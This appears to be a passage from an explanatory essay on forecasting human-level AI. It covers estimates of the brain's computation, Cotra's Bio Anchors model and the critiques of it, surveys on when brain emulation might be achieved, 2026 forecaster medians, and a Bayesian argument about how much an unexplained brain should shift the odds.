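Determining when each neuron fires takes about the same amount of computation again. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP per second for each of about 10¹¹ neurons, which also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The top of that range would be enough to run a simple version of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for every neuron. He thinks the same range probably covers learning too, though he is less sure of this.

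Carlsmith's range could be too low or too high. If imitating one neuron takes an artificial network with several layers, the whole brain could need about 10²¹ FLOP per second, ten thousand times the top of the range. But many neurons may do nearly the same thing as their neighbours, in which case modelling each one would waste computation. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

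Neuromodulators and other signals outside synapses may matter more for explaining the brain than for forecasting machine intelligence. In the worm, they are one reason the wiring diagram fails to predict which neurons affect each other, so nobody could explain the worm without them. But they tend to be slower and less precise than ordinary signals between neurons, so Carlsmith expects them to add little to the computation a simulation needs, however much they matter to the brain.

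A second method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. The brain is between a thousand and a million times as big as the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or something else, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But retinas also anticipate motion and adapt to changes in light. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output more fully may use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which raises the estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, partly because a network may do the retina's job very inefficiently.

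A third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, which is known as Landauer's limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, that is also the most FLOP per second the brain can perform. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because the brain may not compute in a way that fits the assumption, but he thinks it makes much higher figures unlikely.

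Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. In 2020, a single graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10¹⁷. By his best guess, some computers were already fast enough but lacked the right software and perhaps enough memory.

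Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, including Eve Marder, Eric Jonas, Konrad Kording and Grace Lindsay. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also found that ignorance about how the brain processes information weakens every method. That ignorance makes his range thousands of times wider than an engineer would like, but it doesn't bias the estimate in either direction.

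### From a brain to a date

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used such estimates to forecast when developers would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 draft report, which she discusses in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), became known as "Bio Anchors" after the biological quantities it used.

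Training a network takes far more computing than running it, so Cotra needed a figure for the whole of training. One of her anchors was the computing a brain does while a child grows up. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. This was only about ten times what Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 20 times the childhood figure. GPT-4 was not a human-level machine, so a childhood's worth of computing was too little with the methods of the time.

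Cotra gave more weight to anchors that combined the size of a brain with the way artificial networks learn. These anchors estimate training compute by multiplying the computation needed per second of experience, the number of seconds in each training example, and the number of examples. Suppose a network uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training takes 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, as when the network predicts the next word, but 3,600 times as much, or 3.6 × 10³² FLOP, if the network has to work for an hour before getting feedback. Cotra called the length of each example the horizon, and considered horizons from about a second to years.

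Her highest anchor was the computing done by all animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. Tiny nematode worms are so numerous that they account for nearly all of that computing.

She then averaged the anchors, weighting them by how plausible she found them. She also estimated how fast developers' "effective" computing would grow, meaning the computing they can buy, adjusted for improvements in software efficiency. Together, these estimates gave a median date in the early 2050s.

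This calculation doesn't require knowing how a brain sees, remembers or decides. A new theory of memory would change Cotra's date only if it changed the estimate of how much computation memory requires.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, attacked the method in 2021. He argued that biological quantities are almost useless for predicting the date, because a machine would use its resources so differently from a brain. How much computing a machine needs, he said, depends on what its designers know, and one new idea can change it enormously. He also pointed to a history of failed forecasts of this kind, such as Moravec's 1988 prediction, based on the brain's computing power, that human-level machines would arrive by about 2010.

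*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that multiplying rough guesses often works quite well, but only when every guess has some connection to the truth. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if the computing done by ancient worms has no bearing on how much a machine needs, averaging it with other anchors doesn't improve the answer.

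Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, answers critics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the specific weaknesses they raise but still finds the method useful for setting limits. Counting worms makes more sense for that purpose. Evolution did produce human intelligence, so the computing done by every nervous system along the way is a plausible upper limit on the computing required, and including irrelevant worms only raises that limit. But Cotra also included the figure in a weighted average, where the objection to counting worms still holds.

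The comparison between the brain and existing programs had another weakness. Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, noticed that most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They are therefore weak evidence of how efficient the learning programs of 2020 were.

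### The mistake that mattered

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reason was that she now thought it might be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, rather than nearly all the work of a scientist, because the resulting programs could speed up everything else. If people would need ten years to build a machine scientist, AI programmers that made them ten times faster would cut that to one. Her other reasons also came from outside neuroscience. Writing code gives quick feedback, so a program may be able to learn it from short examples, and AI had improved faster than she expected.

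In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about how fast algorithms would improve. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the improvement was about 200%. In total, she had expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold each year, while Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold.

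When the required increase in computation is this large, small differences in annual growth have a large effect on the forecast. Suppose that human-level machines need 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times as much as GPT-3. Starting from 2020, developers would reach that level in about 2042 if computation grew 3.6-fold a year, or about 2032 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's model gave a later date than this simple calculation because she expected growth to slow down. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of her model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

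Cotra based her rate of improvement in algorithms mainly on a study of programs that recognise photographs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

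Alexander thinks the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. If he is right, the largest error was in a number unrelated to biology, although people had argued for years about worms and the computing power of brains. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that this is the kind of error Yudkowsky had warned about. They also point to models that work on a problem for longer before answering, a 2024 advance that Cotra's model left out. Alexander considers this advance too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted.

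Nobody has yet built a human-level machine, so the forecast of one in the 2050s has failed only by comparison with what forecasters believed in 2026. Both sides of this argument nonetheless treat it as a failed forecast. The errors in growth rates are real, since people have measured those rates. Nobody knows whether 10³⁵ FLOP, or any other figure, is enough to build such a machine.

### Forecasts for copying a brain

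Whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software, was the second of Allen's three possible routes. Progress on this route does depend directly on neuroscience.

Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that even this route needs no understanding, because scanners let people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Someone who knows nothing about music can copy a vinyl record, but Allen and Greaves had already explained why a brain is harder to copy. They wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

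Evidence from worms supports Allen and Greaves, since Randi and colleagues' simulation predicted badly even though it used the complete wiring diagram. Emulating a worm doesn't require knowing what its neurons are for, but it does require knowing how each one responds to its inputs, which scans do not yet show.

In 2025 Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues published the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which updates a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The report divides brain emulation into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and building models that run. Researchers have done all three to some extent in worms, flies and young zebrafish, though no model yet reproduces the full range of an animal's behavior. Nobody has a complete map of the connections in a whole mammal brain, or anything close to a complete recording of its activity.

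Five electron microscopes took about six months to map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At that rate, they would take around 600,000 years to map a human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. More and faster microscopes could greatly reduce that time, and software could do most of the tracing. Recording brain activity is harder to speed up, because brain tissue scatters light. Carlsmith estimates that a supercomputer of 2020 was fast enough to run a suitable model, so computing power is probably not the main obstacle.

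Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a paper published in PLOS ONE in 2025. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of synapses, but there was no consensus on which physical details matter. The median respondent gave a probability of about 40% that it would be possible in theory to create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain alone.

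The survey also asked when emulation would be achieved for different animals, and the median answers were about 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Some of the researchers who ran the survey work on preserving brains, so they have an interest in the answers, and neuroscientists who think the subject is silly may not have replied. Even so, respondents expected emulating the worm to take about another 20 years, although biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986.

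### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasts for human-level machines in general are much earlier than this, but they vary a lot, partly because they define the goal differently.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The survey asked about a machine that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a machine existed before 2100. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median answer leaves out cases where the machine arrives later or never, so the chance of having one by that date is nearer 40% than 50%. Based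 on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks the median expert has been substantially underestimating progress.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has separate questions for two kinds of machine. The "weakly general" one has to pass a fairly easy conversation test, do well on a reading puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The "general" one has to pass a longer and harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car from its instructions. Assembling the car requires a robot, but meeting the institute's definition does not.

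| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
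| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 | Emulation of a human brain | About 2125 |

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, predicts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model uses METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete to estimate how much effective compute this milestone would require. The 2026 update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

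Extrapolating such a trend is simple but may not be reliable. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at between 4 and 4.5 months. If systems can now do half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that length doubles every four months, they will be able to do half of the tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) after 3.4 doublings, or roughly 14 months. But METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to this estimate, and a machine that replaces programmers would still not be a human-level machine in the full sense.

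Only the last forecast in the table clearly depends on progress in neuroscience. The AI Futures Project's calculation uses tasks and computing, and doesn't include discoveries about the brain. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute use definitions based on performance. Individual forecasters may still have chosen a late date because they think, as Jeff Hawkins does, that engineers will need to learn more about brains, but the median doesn't show their reasons.

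This leaves a gap of about 75 years between the experts' median for human-level machines and the neuroscientists' median for emulation. The two groups answered different questions, so the exact gap means little. Still, the dates are consistent if most forecasters expect engineers to build human-level machines without copying a brain.

### How much should an unexplained brain change the odds?

Someone who believes that the brain's mysteries make human-level machines unlikely to arrive soon can put the argument into numbers. Suppose Maria starts with even odds that such machines are near, then considers that nobody has explained the brain. How much this should change her estimate depends on how likely the brain was to be unexplained if the machines are near, compared with if they are not.

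Suppose first that these probabilities are 90% and 95%. Out of 1,000 imaginary cases, machines are near in 500, and the brain is unexplained in 450 of those and in 475 of the other 500. Maria knows she is in one of the 925 cases with an unexplained brain. Machines are near in 450 of them, so her probability that machines are near falls from 50% to about 49%.

Now suppose the first probability is only 30%. Machine intelligence is then near in 150 of the 625 cases where the brain is unexplained, so her probability falls to 24%.

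Both sides can accept the 95%, since almost everyone expects the brain to be unexplained if human-level machines are far away. They disagree about how likely it is to be unexplained if those machines are near. Kokotajlo and Steven Byrnes argue that engineers can match what a brain does without explaining how it does it, so they should choose a figure close to 95%. Allen and Greaves thought the software required a deep understanding of cognition, so they should choose a much lower one.

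Suppose that if human-level machines are near, there is a 5% chance that engineers are relying on an explanation of the brain that they already have. In the other 95% of cases, the brain is irrelevant to their work and is unexplained with the usual probability of 95%. The probability that the brain is unexplained, if machines are near, is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Maria should choose 30% instead only if she thinks the chance that engineers are relying on such an explanation is about 68%, rather than 5%.

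That opinion was more reasonable in 2011 than it is now, because developers have made so much progress without an explanation of the brain. Someone could still think that the last few abilities, such as learning for months without forgetting, will have to come from neuroscience. But the explanation might arrive in the next few years, shortly before the machines do, so the lack of one today would be only weak evidence that the machines are far off.

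The meaning of "unexplained" matters too. Hawkins thinks engineers need a working understanding of the neocortex, so he should worry about the lack of that. The lack of a complete understanding is a poor guide, because if Jeff Lichtman is right that nobody will ever have one, it was certain to be missing today whether machine intelligence is near or far. The probability that it would be missing is 100% in both cases, so Maria should stay at 50%. Landgrebe and Smith would say she was wrong to start at 50%, but their objection depends on their claim that engineers have to emulate the brain, and the fact that the brain is still a mystery doesn't support that claim.

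Maria also shouldn't count the same fact twice. If she chose even odds partly because the brain seemed so hard to understand, she shouldn't lower her probability again for that reason. If she had other reasons to start at 80%, even the 30% figure would lower her probability only to 56%.
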